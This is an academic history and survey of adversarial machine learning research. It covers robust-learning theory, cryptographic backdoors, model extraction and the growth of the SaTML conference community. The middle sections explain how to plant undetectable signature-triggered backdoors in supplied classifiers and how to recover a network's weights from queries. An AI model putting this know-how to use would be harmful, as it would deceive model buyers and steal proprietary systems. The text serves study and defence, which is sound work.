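By early 2018 attackers were breaking most new defences. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons:

- no robust classifier exists
- finding one takes too much training data
- the data would be enough, but finding one takes too much computation
- researchers have not yet found the right algorithm

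People recognise objects despite small changes to a picture, which counts against the first explanation, that no robust classifier exists. Schmidt and colleagues had given some support to the second, that robust learning needs too much data. They described a problem in which ordinary learning needs only one example, while robust learning needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that for a broad range of problems, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples.

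For their main result, which concerns computation, they constructed a problem with two classes in which each example is a list of n + 1 numbers. The first number is 0 in one class and a small value ρ in the other. A linear classifier can easily learn to separate the classes using this number, but an attacker who can change an input by ρ can erase the difference. The other n numbers look like Gaussian noise, but in a few hidden directions the values of each class form evenly spaced clusters, and the clusters of one class fall in the gaps between those of the other.

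Anyone who knows the hidden directions can tell the classes apart even after changes much larger than ρ. Finding the directions is hard because both combs match a normal distribution in mean, variance and higher moments, up to a high order. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for learners that access the data only through averages, which theorists call the statistical query model. Most learning algorithms fit the model, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks. The number of queries such a learner needs grows exponentially with a power of n, even if it gets each average far more precisely than any practical amount of data would allow. In the terms that Ilyas and colleagues introduced a year later, the first number is a useful but non-robust feature, and robust features exist but are computationally infeasible for these learners to find.

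Six months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction to averages with a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) added problems in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. It also showed that any problem for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn would yield new cryptographic tools.

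All these problems are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues proved that robust learning can be infeasible, but not that it is infeasible for photographs. They called hardness for natural data the most important open question, and pointed out that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes classifiers with adversarial examples that no attacker with realistic computing power can find. Mądry and colleagues had hoped for this kind of security in 2017, but these classifiers achieve it by using cryptography in a specially designed problem.

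### Why robust learning may need a vote

Other theorists ignored computing time and asked how many examples robust learning takes. They describe a learner by its class of classifiers, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane in two. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can assign two labels to the points in every possible way. The VC dimension of a class, a measure of its flexibility, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

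Suppose a class has VC dimension d and contains a classifier that makes no errors. A learner then needs on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples to get its error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. It does nearly as well as this by picking any classifier in the class that fits its training data.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that every "proper" learner, meaning one that has to choose a classifier from the original class, can fail to learn robustly however much data it has, even when the VC dimension is 1. This includes the obvious method of picking a classifier that fits every permitted change to every training example, which is an idealised form of adversarial training.

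A small version of their construction shows why. Take 300 widely spaced points, all with the correct label "plus". Each classifier in the class answers "plus" everywhere except at 100 spots, each very close to a different one of the 300 points. No two classifiers share a spot. An attacker can therefore fool each classifier at 100 of the points but not at the other 200. The class can never give two points all four combinations of labels, so its VC dimension is 1.

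If the data come only from the 200 points where one particular classifier is safe, a learner that has seen 100 of them must still choose a classifier that fails at 100 points. It can choose one that fails only at points it has not seen, but half of those 200 unseen points belong to the data, and the learner cannot determine which half. On average, the chosen classifier fails on at least 50 of the 200 points in the data, an error rate of at least 25%.

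A majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem, because at most one of them is wrong at any spot and the vote is therefore "plus" everywhere. The solution is "improper" because no single classifier in the class outputs "plus" everywhere. More data would also help in this small example, so Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many such classes of growing size into one and kept the VC dimension at 1.

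They also proved that every class with a finite VC dimension has an improper learner that succeeds. Their bound on the number of examples was roughly d × d\*, where d is the VC dimension and d\* is the dual VC dimension, which is close to d for linear classifiers but can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives an extra condition under which a proper learner is enough, and suggests that most natural classes meet it.

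Improving the bound took seven years. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found an optimal learner for each combination of class and permitted changes, but could not say how many examples it needed in terms of d. According to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), the known bounds were still exponential in the VC dimension. Two papers then settled the question within about a month.

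Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, used an old technique called bagging. The learner draws many random samples from its training data, trains a robust classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. This method needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the same as without an attacker. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same bound with a vote among classifiers trained on random subsets, chosen by flipping a coin for each example. They also matched the ordinary bound, (d + log(1/δ))/ε², for the case where every classifier in the class makes some errors.

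Their proof is short. If a subset includes an example, the classifier trained on it is right about every permitted change to that example. Its mistakes therefore reveal which examples the subset left out. Suppose that for q of the training examples, the vote of the classifiers trained without that example gets some change to it wrong. Then at least a sixteenth of all subsets produce classifiers with q/5 or more such mistakes. One particular pattern of mistakes can come only from subsets that leave out all the examples concerned, at most a share 2^(−q/5) of the total. A class with VC dimension d can produce only about (eq/d)^d patterns, so

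2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d,

which is impossible once q reaches 60d. However large the training set, the vote fails on at most 60d examples when they are left out.

Robustness thus requires no extra data in the worst case over all distributions, apart from a constant factor. This is consistent with the findings of Schmidt and colleagues, who studied particular distributions on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. Robust learning may still be slow, because the proofs assume perfect robust training, which adversarial training only approximates. Montasser also proved that for some classes, any learner that relies on perfect robust training must run it at least d\* times, no matter how much data it has.

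The VC dimension of a large neural network usually exceeds the number of its training images, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for such a network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks by a similar vote, but they have not tested this. With Mądry's seven-step attack, training ten networks for the vote would take about eighty times the computation of training one ordinary network.

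### A digital signature as a trigger

An outside company that supplies a model may itself be the attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires such a company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates, and then sells applicants instructions for small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

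The trigger is a digital signature, which Shafi Goldwasser had helped to define in the 1980s. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. With the secret key, the signer can sign any message, and anybody can check the signature with the public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge one. The attack works as follows:

1. The company trains an ordinary classifier.
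2. It treats most of each application as a message, and some unimportant digits as a place for a signature.
3. It adds a checker containing the public key. The classifier's answer stands unless the digits hold a valid signature of the message, in which case the model gives the answer the company wants.
4. To have a loan approved, the company signs the application and writes the signature into those digits.

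A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. In the black-box version, the tester can only query the model. This construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all of cryptography depends on that assumption. The bank can test as many applications as it likes without finding a valid signature. Even someone who has seen several triggered applications cannot produce a new one.

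A tester who can read the model's code might notice the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a backdoor that stays hidden from a white-box tester, for a simple kind of network that labels an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Honest training draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company follows the same procedure on the same data, but chooses each gᵢ so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. This reverses the sign of every term and flips the label. Telling these numbers from random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. However, the secret vector is the same for every input, so anyone who compares one input before and after the change can learn the vector and use the backdoor too.

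The result implies that a buyer cannot tell whether a delivered model is robust by inspecting it. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust models, and a company can plant an undetectable backdoor in one. Every input to the backdoored model then has an adversarial example, but the model still passes every efficient test that the honestly trained one passes.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who can only query the model, whatever the training method. For someone with full access to the model, they proved this only for networks with one hidden layer of random features, and they called that result a proof of concept. They left open whether someone could hide such a backdoor in a deep network whose layers all change during training.

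They also examined ways to make a suspect model safe:

- Further training may have no effect, because the company can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.
- The company could prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers as well, and it helps little if the buyer is paying for expertise and has no procedure to prescribe.
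- The buyer can use a form of randomised smoothing. This works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, but a company that knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor from a model without finding out whether it has one. They compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

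The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. This works even if the program is wrong on x + y, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

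The same approach works for a model whose correct output is close to a linear function of its n inputs. To predict the output at x\*, the defender picks two random points on a line with x\*, each of which looks, on its own, like an ordinary random input. The defender queries the model at both points and uses the line through the two answers to estimate the output at x\*, then repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. An attacker may have corrupted the model at x\* and everywhere near it, which would defeat randomised smoothing, but must leave the model accurate on most inputs, or the buyer would notice in a quick accuracy test.

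This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, while training a new linear model takes about n examples. However, it multiplies small errors in the model's answers by a factor of about n. Goldwasser and colleagues reduced this factor to about n^0.9 when the noise in the true labels is harmless, and gave similar methods for polynomials and for a family of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

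These methods need no security assumption about the model, but they do assume that the correct labels follow one of these simple patterns. Nobody has shown this for photographs or loan decisions. Where labels are nearly linear, a buyer could often train a model without outside help. Goldwasser and colleagues described their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models.

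Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied backdoor removal in the same year under nearly opposite rules. Their attacker chooses the distribution of the data, but the input the defender must classify is random. They found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others, so whether it is possible depends heavily on what the attacker controls.

### Recovering a network's weights like a secret key

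Query-based extraction had started with linear models. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that extracting a neural network is a cryptanalysis problem. A neural network is structured like a block cipher, which alternates linear steps that involve a secret key with fixed nonlinear steps. The network's linear steps use secret weights, and its nonlinear step is usually the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Unlike ciphers, which cryptographers had spent decades strengthening against attackers who choose the inputs, neural networks had not been designed to withstand such attacks.

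The attack looks for points where a ReLU switches on. Take a network with two inputs and a single neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 · max(0, 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6).

The attacker does not know the four numbers 5, 3, 2 and −6. When the attacker holds x₂ at zero and raises x₁, the output stays at zero until x₁ reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 15, so the neuron switches on at (2, 0). From that point, raising x₂ gives a slope of 10, and lowering it gives a slope of zero. The slopes in the x₁ and x₂ directions are 15 and 10, so the two weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. If the weights are 3 and 2, the constant must be −6, because the neuron's input is zero at (2, 0). The attacker cannot separate the factor of 5 from the weights but does not need to, since max(0, 15x₁ + 10x₂ − 30) is the same function.

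In a larger network other neurons add slopes of their own, and the attacker sees only how the total slope changes at the switching point. This leaves one thing undecided. For any number u,

max(0, u) = u + max(0, −u),

so a neuron with weights 3 and 2 makes the same kink as one with weights −3 and −2, and other neurons could account for the remaining u. The attacker has to find the sign of every neuron before removing the layer and starting on the next one. In general, Carlini and colleagues could do this only by trying every combination, which for a layer of 256 neurons means 2^256 attempts.

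Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found the signs without this search. Their main method nudges the input so that the value entering one neuron changes a lot while the others change little. The change reaches the output only if the neuron is on, because otherwise the ReLU blocks it. Comparing nudges in opposite directions at about 200 points was enough to tell which side had the neuron on, for most neurons. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the number of neurons.

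Both attacks needed the network's exact numerical scores. Many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "car", so the attacker cannot measure slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack for this case, but its running time was exponential. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, avoided the exponential running time by following the boundary between two labels. This boundary usually bends where a neuron switches and is flat elsewhere, so the bends reveal the switching points.

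| Presented at | Source | Network attacked | Attacker sees | Result of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRYPTO 2020 | Carlini and colleagues | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | Exact score | Parameters recovered with about 3 million queries in under an hour |
| EUROCRYPT 2024 | Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 hidden layers, about 1.2 million parameters | Exact scores | Signs of all 2,048 neurons in 32 minutes on 256 cores |
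| EUROCRYPT 2025 | Carlini and colleagues | 4 hidden layers, 935,370 parameters | Label only | Parameters recovered on one server |

The 2024 experiment covered only the signs, and the method for the other parameters came from the 2020 paper. The claim that label-only attacks run in polynomial time also has an exception. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that a single neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack. The attacker has to see the neuron switch, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks, and ignoring the neuron causes a significant error. They proposed recovering the missing information from later layers. How much this matters depends on how often such neurons occur, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no always-on neurons in their trained networks.

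Work on the remaining restrictions continued in September 2026. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses the whole label-only attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know how many layers and neurons the network has. The networks in the table are still far smaller and simpler than commercial language models, which have billions of parameters and more complicated layers.

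### Shamir's geometric explanations

Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, co-wrote both EUROCRYPT papers. He had already proposed two explanations for why adversarial examples exist.

In the 2019 paper *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir and three colleagues argued that a network with m classes should have adversarial examples that differ from the original in only about m inputs. Near any given image, a ReLU network's m scores are linear functions of the inputs, so freely adjusting m inputs is roughly enough to set all m scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that means changing about ten of the 3,072 colour values. But those values may have to change a great deal, so the argument explains attacks on a handful of pixels better than the faint changes to whole pictures that Szegedy and colleagues found.

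*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), by Shamir and two others, proposes an explanation for attacks that make faint changes across an image. Natural images occupy only a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. In this account, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the surface, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. A short step away from the surface then crosses the boundary while hardly changing the picture. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, and so does training on random noise, because most directions in pixel space lead away from the surface. This fits the link between noise and attacks that Ford and colleagues had measured.

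This conflicts with the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial training makes a network rely on different features. They rebuilt images from robust features, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network. Dimples alone cannot easily explain this result, because the training included no attacks to deepen the dimples. The model also has difficulty explaining linear classifiers, which have adversarial examples even though their boundaries are flat. It is hard to test on photographs, because nobody knows exactly where the surface of natural images lies.

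### Few defences in use

Theorists changed engineers' assumptions more than their tools. A company can no longer assume that returning only labels will keep a small ReLU network secret, though limiting queries would still slow an attack that needs millions of them. A buyer who cannot trust a supplier has reason to ask who chose the random numbers used in training, because no accuracy test would reveal this.

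None of the defences in these papers has had the practical success of adversarial training, which machine learning researchers developed by experimenting with networks. Each depends on a condition that large models do not clearly meet, such as perfect robust training or nearly linear labels. Differential privacy shows that a cryptographic definition can become a practical tool, but it took ten years to reach deep networks. Its users could also add noise during their own training, whereas the buyer of a backdoored model has no control over how the supplier trained it.

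## From workshops to a joint conference, 2017 to 2026

Theorists and cryptographers already had conferences that would accept their results. People who wanted to discuss attacks and defences with both security and machine learning researchers had AISec, a workshop held alongside CCS since 2008, and a few irregular meetings. From 2017 they organised workshops at the main conferences of both fields, and in 2023 they started a conference.

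### Workshops at both fields' conferences

In December 2017, ten years after Lippmann and Laskov's workshop, NIPS again hosted one on machine learning and computer security. Its organisers, Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues, in *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, wrote that traditional security rests on well-defined attack models and proofs. They gave three reasons why machine learning had nothing comparable:

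- Attackers can approach a learning system from many different angles.
- Nobody can easily trace where its data came from, so it is unclear which parts of the system an attacker can reach.
- There were no clear formal definitions of security that suited such systems.

The Dagstuhl participants had asked for such a definition five years earlier, and the 2017 organisers tried to get one written. In their *Call for Papers*, they told authors to explain how their work related to security, for instance by describing an attack model, and invited white papers on threat models and definitions.

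Eleven of the 13 people on the workshop's programme committee came from just three universities, Berkeley, Stanford and Pennsylvania State. The workshop limited new papers to four pages and had a separate track for papers that had already appeared elsewhere. A workshop like this is a good place to discuss work, but presenting there adds little to the publication record that hiring committees rely on.

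In May 2018 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy hosted a workshop on deep learning and security, with Goodfellow as keynote speaker. In 2019 ICML held one on the security and privacy of machine learning.

The organisers of *Towards Trustworthy ML*, a workshop at ICLR 2020, wrote that much research concentrated on well-defined problems that suit mathematics but are hard to translate into threats to real systems. They thought researchers were choosing problems because they were sharply defined, whereas the 2017 organisers had wanted sharper definitions. They offered to accept unconventional ideas even if the first solutions performed worse than known techniques. They also invited people who study fairness and ethics, arguing that memorised training data, adversarial examples and biased decisions can all be seen as forms of instability in a model.

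### Dagstuhl, July 2022

Dagstuhl hosted another seminar on the subject in July 2022. Its four organisers were Nicholas Carlini, who had started in security, Battista Biggio, who had started in pattern recognition, and Pavel Laskov and Konrad Rieck, who had worked between the two fields for more than a decade. Five of the 24 participants worked for companies, including Google, Facebook and Huawei.

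Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, in *Security of Machine Learning*, their report on the week, list four themes:

- attacks, including which ones are likely in practice and where they will occur besides images
- defences, and whether they can be useful under realistic threat models
- foundations, including whether anyone can formalise robustness and what guarantees to expect
- explainability, meaning how explanations of a model's decisions relate to attacks, and whether people can trust them

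In his talk, Giovanni Apruzzese of the University of Liechtenstein argued that peer reviewers had become so used to a few benchmark datasets that they accepted papers with almost no information about how the data was collected, and were harder on papers that used unfamiliar data. His examples of accepted papers came from both machine learning and security conferences, including ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and CCS. Security conferences had rejected his paper on 5G phone networks four times, each time partly because reviewers thought details about the datasets were missing. The details were in the appendix, which he suspected no reviewer had read. His account of his own rejections is weak evidence about reviewing in general, but the other participants who discussed benchmarks shared his concern.

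Apruzzese and three others formed a working group on real-world security. They thought that researchers had written too many papers about attacks on computer vision and too few about areas such as finance, which may attract more attackers. They blamed incentives that discourage research on real systems. Getting permission to test a company's system can take months and require a confidentiality agreement, while testing without permission risks legal trouble. If the attack works, the company fixes the flaw, and nobody else can reproduce the result or try to improve on it. The group listed four papers on attacks against real systems, each with fewer than 60 citations, although one was only a year old. Several participants later worked together to study the gap between research and practice.

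Another group, which included Carlini, Laskov and researchers from Facebook and the antivirus company NortonLifeLock, discussed how to measure the effort an attack takes, rather than whether it is possible. They agreed that the number of queries an attacker needs would be a useful measure in most cases, but the right statistic depends on the attacker's goal. The median matters for someone trying to get one particular film past a copyright filter, while someone who wants to post nude pictures, and does not mind which ones get through, needs only enough queries for the easiest cases.

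Suppose five pictures would take 100, 2,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 90,000 queries. The median is 10,000, but an attacker who gives up on each picture after 100 queries will get one through within 500. The group also pointed out that a service can ban accounts that submit many slightly different versions of one input. The attacker then needs many accounts, and the defender has to catch the fake ones, which is a familiar security problem.

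### The founding of SaTML

In May 2022, Papernot announced the first edition of a joint conference, the *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (SaTML), on a machine learning mailing list (Papernot, 2022). He chaired the programme committee with Patrick McDaniel, with whom he had proposed defensive distillation. They wanted to improve the understanding of vulnerabilities in machine learning and to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community".

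SaTML's sponsor came only from the computer security field. Four days after the announcement, *2022 TCSP Business Meeting* (2022) presented SaTML as a new conference under the IEEE Technical Community on Security and Privacy, which also oversees the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

In its first call, IEEE SaTML's *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the organisers asked for three types of paper:

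- research papers of up to 12 pages, with new work, evidence or ideas
- "systematization of knowledge" papers of the same length, which bring order to an established area or test its long-held beliefs, a format that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also uses
- position papers of at least five pages, which could take up controversial questions

The position papers suited a field whose researchers still disagreed about which problems were worth solving. The topics were similar to those of the 2020 workshop and included fairness, accountability and transparency as well as attacks and defences.

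### From Raleigh to Munich

The first conference took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. It had 140 attendees and accepted 40 of 152 submissions, according to slides from the IEEE Technical Community on Security and Privacy's *2023 TCSP Business Meeting* (2023). The second, in Toronto in April 2024, accepted 34 of 158. A month later, the group's *2024 TCSP Business Meeting* (2024) put attendance at 200, but the figure in the following year's slides was 163.

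Much of the Toronto programme covered topics other than adversarial robustness. Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, describes a first keynote on watermarks, which identify text and images as AI-generated, and a second on auditing models. Attacks and defences took up most of the third day. Papernot, who chaired the conference with the privacy researcher Carmela Troncoso, told Wyllie that the community he and others had begun to assemble at workshops and conferences now had "its own home".

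According to dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*, the third edition met in Copenhagen in April 2025. The fourth met in Munich in March 2026. Rieck, whose 2011 slides had criticised both communities, chaired the Munich programme with Rachel Cummings of Columbia University, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026). IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists among the keynote speakers Monika Henzinger, who works on algorithms, the machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt, and Lorenzo Cavallaro, who studies malware detection.

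The conference had grown by then. IEEE SaTML's *Program* lists 21 papers for the first day in Munich alone, compared with 34 for the whole Toronto meeting. Each accepted submission had a poster, and the poster numbers went up to 123, but these may be submission numbers with gaps rather than a count of accepted papers.

One paper from the first day is an example of work that could answer the 2020 complaint. François Frankart and colleagues attacked models that detect fraud on Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments and other transactions. Most earlier research let the attacker change a model's inputs directly. A fraudster can change them only by making and paying for new, valid transactions, because the model computes its inputs from the transactions on record. Frankart and colleagues used the model's gradients to find changes to the inputs that might fool it, then searched for transactions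 that would produce those changes. Two or three cheap transactions fooled one type of network 78.4% of the time, but another type resisted 85.2% of the attacks.

### How the conferences review papers

Computer security and machine learning divide up reviewing very differently. *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reports that 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews for the security conference NDSS in 2025, or about 22 each. The machine learning conference ICLR (2025) had 18,325 reviewers, who read an average of 2.6 papers each.

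A small committee can keep to a common standard, but its members may be overworked. In NDSS Symposium's *NDSS'25 Insights* (2025), programme co-chair Christina Pöpper warned of burnout and rushed evaluations. ICLR reviewers have a light load, but the conference more than doubled their number in one year, so many were probably new to the job. This makes it harder to find someone qualified to judge each defence, a problem Carlini had already pointed out in 2020.

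The two fields also treat revisions differently, and practice varies within security. At NDSS in 2025, the committee eventually accepted 87.3% of the papers it had sent back for major revision. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy lists only two possible decisions for 2026 and 2027, acceptance and rejection. At ICLR, authors answer reviewers in a public discussion and can upload new versions of the paper during it.

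SaTML combined several of these practices. In the call for 2025, IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the organisers set out the following process:

1. Two reviewers read each paper. If the chairs see no path to acceptance, they reject it at this point to save reviewers' time.
2. The surviving papers go on to a two-week discussion. Authors exchange anonymous messages with the reviewers, may present new results that clarify open questions, and respond to comments by changing the paper itself.
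3. The committee accepts the paper, rejects it, or invites a major revision.
4. The same reviewers read the revised paper and either accept or reject it.

This could help with defences in particular. A reviewer who suspects that a paper used a weak attack can ask for a stronger one and see the result before deciding. The Sabre team faced this kind of challenge from Carlini only after a conference had accepted their paper. The process still depends on a reviewer who knows what to ask for, and neither the 2023 nor the 2025 call requires authors to test a defence with an adaptive attack.

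SaTML also requires anyone submitting a paper that another conference rejected to attach the most recent reviews, unedited except to keep them anonymous, and explain how they dealt with them. This rule may matter as much as the previous one, because it makes it harder to resubmit a flawed paper unchanged until it reaches a more lenient committee.

SaTML has used submission software from both fields. It took its first submissions through OpenReview, which the machine learning conference ICLR uses, and by 2025 it had moved to HotCRP, which the IEEE community provides for its security conferences.

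### A merger or a third community

SaTML is small compared with the conferences it draws on. The figures for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy come from the IEEE Technical Community on Security and Privacy's *2025 TCSP Business Meeting* (2025).

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML 2023 | 152 | 40 | 26% |
| SaTML 2024 | 158 | 34 | 22% |
| NDSS 2025 | 1,311 | 211 | 16% |
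| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2025 | 1,740 | 256 | 15% |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |

The larger conferences cover much more than attacks on models, so the totals exaggerate the difference. But machine learning and AI security was the largest topic at NDSS in 2025, among both accepted and rejected papers. If more than about a sixth of the accepted papers were on this topic, NDSS alone published more work on it than SaTML, which had accepted 34 papers in 2024. At ICLR, a share of 1% would have been enough to exceed that number. Between 2019 and 2025, Carlini's list of adversarial example papers grew by about 34 every six days on average.

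SaTML also barely grew between its first two editions, while submissions to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rose from 1,147 in 2023 to 1,463 in 2024. At NDSS they nearly doubled, from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 in 2025. Pöpper thinks a promotion in Chinese conference rankings brought in many of the new papers, so interest in AI does not explain all of that increase. Still, security researchers evidently kept sending their machine learning papers to the conferences they already knew.

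SaTML has therefore added a meeting place without replacing any. Papernot's remark about a home fits a third community better than a merger of security and machine learning. This community still has ties to computer security. Papernot, a founder of SaTML, was a programme chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy for 2026, and the symposium lists him again for 2027, so he has helped to decide which papers it publishes.

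The workshops have continued too. ACM held the 18th AISec in Taipei in October 2025, still alongside CCS, with a keynote on securing AI agents. In 2026 organisers started new workshops at both machine learning and security conferences. Andresini (2026), in *CFP STAI@ECML-PLDD*, announced one on secure and trustworthy AI at ECML PKDD, the machine learning conference where Biggio and colleagues presented their evasion attack in 2013. Cazzaro (2026), in *Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems*, announced another at ESORICS, a European security conference.

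Some of the newer meetings focus on a particular technology. For May 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy lists a workshop on secure AI agents and another on verifying how developers build AI, but none devoted to deep learning security. A one-day meeting at Stanford in June 2026 covered agents, backdoors, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads.

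## Testing academic threat models against practice, 2021 to 2025

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) criticised much of the field's research in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which was on the programme of the first SaTML in February 2023. They argued that researchers, including those who publish at security conferences, study attackers unlike the ones companies face. Four of the six authors worked for companies, and one of them, Hyrum Anderson, had given a talk on this gap between research and practice in 2021.

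The idea came from the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, which Kathrin Grosse opened by presenting a survey of practitioners. When asked about defending their models, they typically answered, "Why do so?" According to Apruzzese and colleagues, participants from industry kept remarking that real attackers guess.

### Eighty-eight papers from security conferences

The four main security conferences published 1,549 papers from 2019 to 2021. Apruzzese's team found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks, and two members of the team independently read each one. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning. Five used malware and two used phishing pages, although the field began with such applications.

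| What the papers did | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|
| Used images | 63% |
| Released code | 51% |
| Did not mention costs | 27% |
| Tested a system or model in real use | 20% |

More than half of the papers measured resources used or performance lost, usually as the number of queries or the drop in accuracy. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's working time. The share of papers using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021, while the share releasing code rose from about 25% to 65%. The review doesn't cover later years or the machine learning conferences, so it supports criticism only of security researchers in that period.

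A test on a single model leaves out the other defences an attacker would face in practice. A spammer on Facebook, for example, has to get past four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth judges the content, and researchers usually attack a model like those in this layer. An attack that needs thousands of quick queries would probably fail at the first layer, and a blocked spammer cannot tell which layer was responsible. This account comes from the company itself and gives no figures on how well each layer works.

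### Phishing pages from July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real attacks. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then obtained records from a security company whose detector compares images of web pages with those of well-known brands.

In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the tricks were simple:

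- 25 pages changed the style of the company's name.
- 23 blurred the logo.
- 20 cropped it or other parts of the page.
- 16 left out the company's name.

Phishers had used such tricks for decades against software that reads text in images. The team found no sign that the attackers had used gradients, but admitted that only the attackers could confirm this.

The sample is also weak because it contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A skilled attacker would aim for a confident mistake, as Biggio's group did in 2013 when they pushed scores well past the threshold, and such a page would never have reached an analyst. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks and that these can confuse a commercial detector, but it cannot rule out that some attackers used gradients. Simple tricks don't always work, though. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan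 (2022) found that some phishing detectors were immune to their most realistic attacks.

### What two contests measured

In a 2021 contest, competitors had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for each page, and the organisers ranked equally successful teams by how few queries they had made. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

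The winners, two people from the security company Kaspersky, finished on the last of the 42 days. The competitor in third place worked alone and finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work. They wrote that the winners took eight times as long, but 84 person-days is seven times 12, and neither figure measures hours worked. The winners made their first submission on day 31, and nobody recorded what they did before then.

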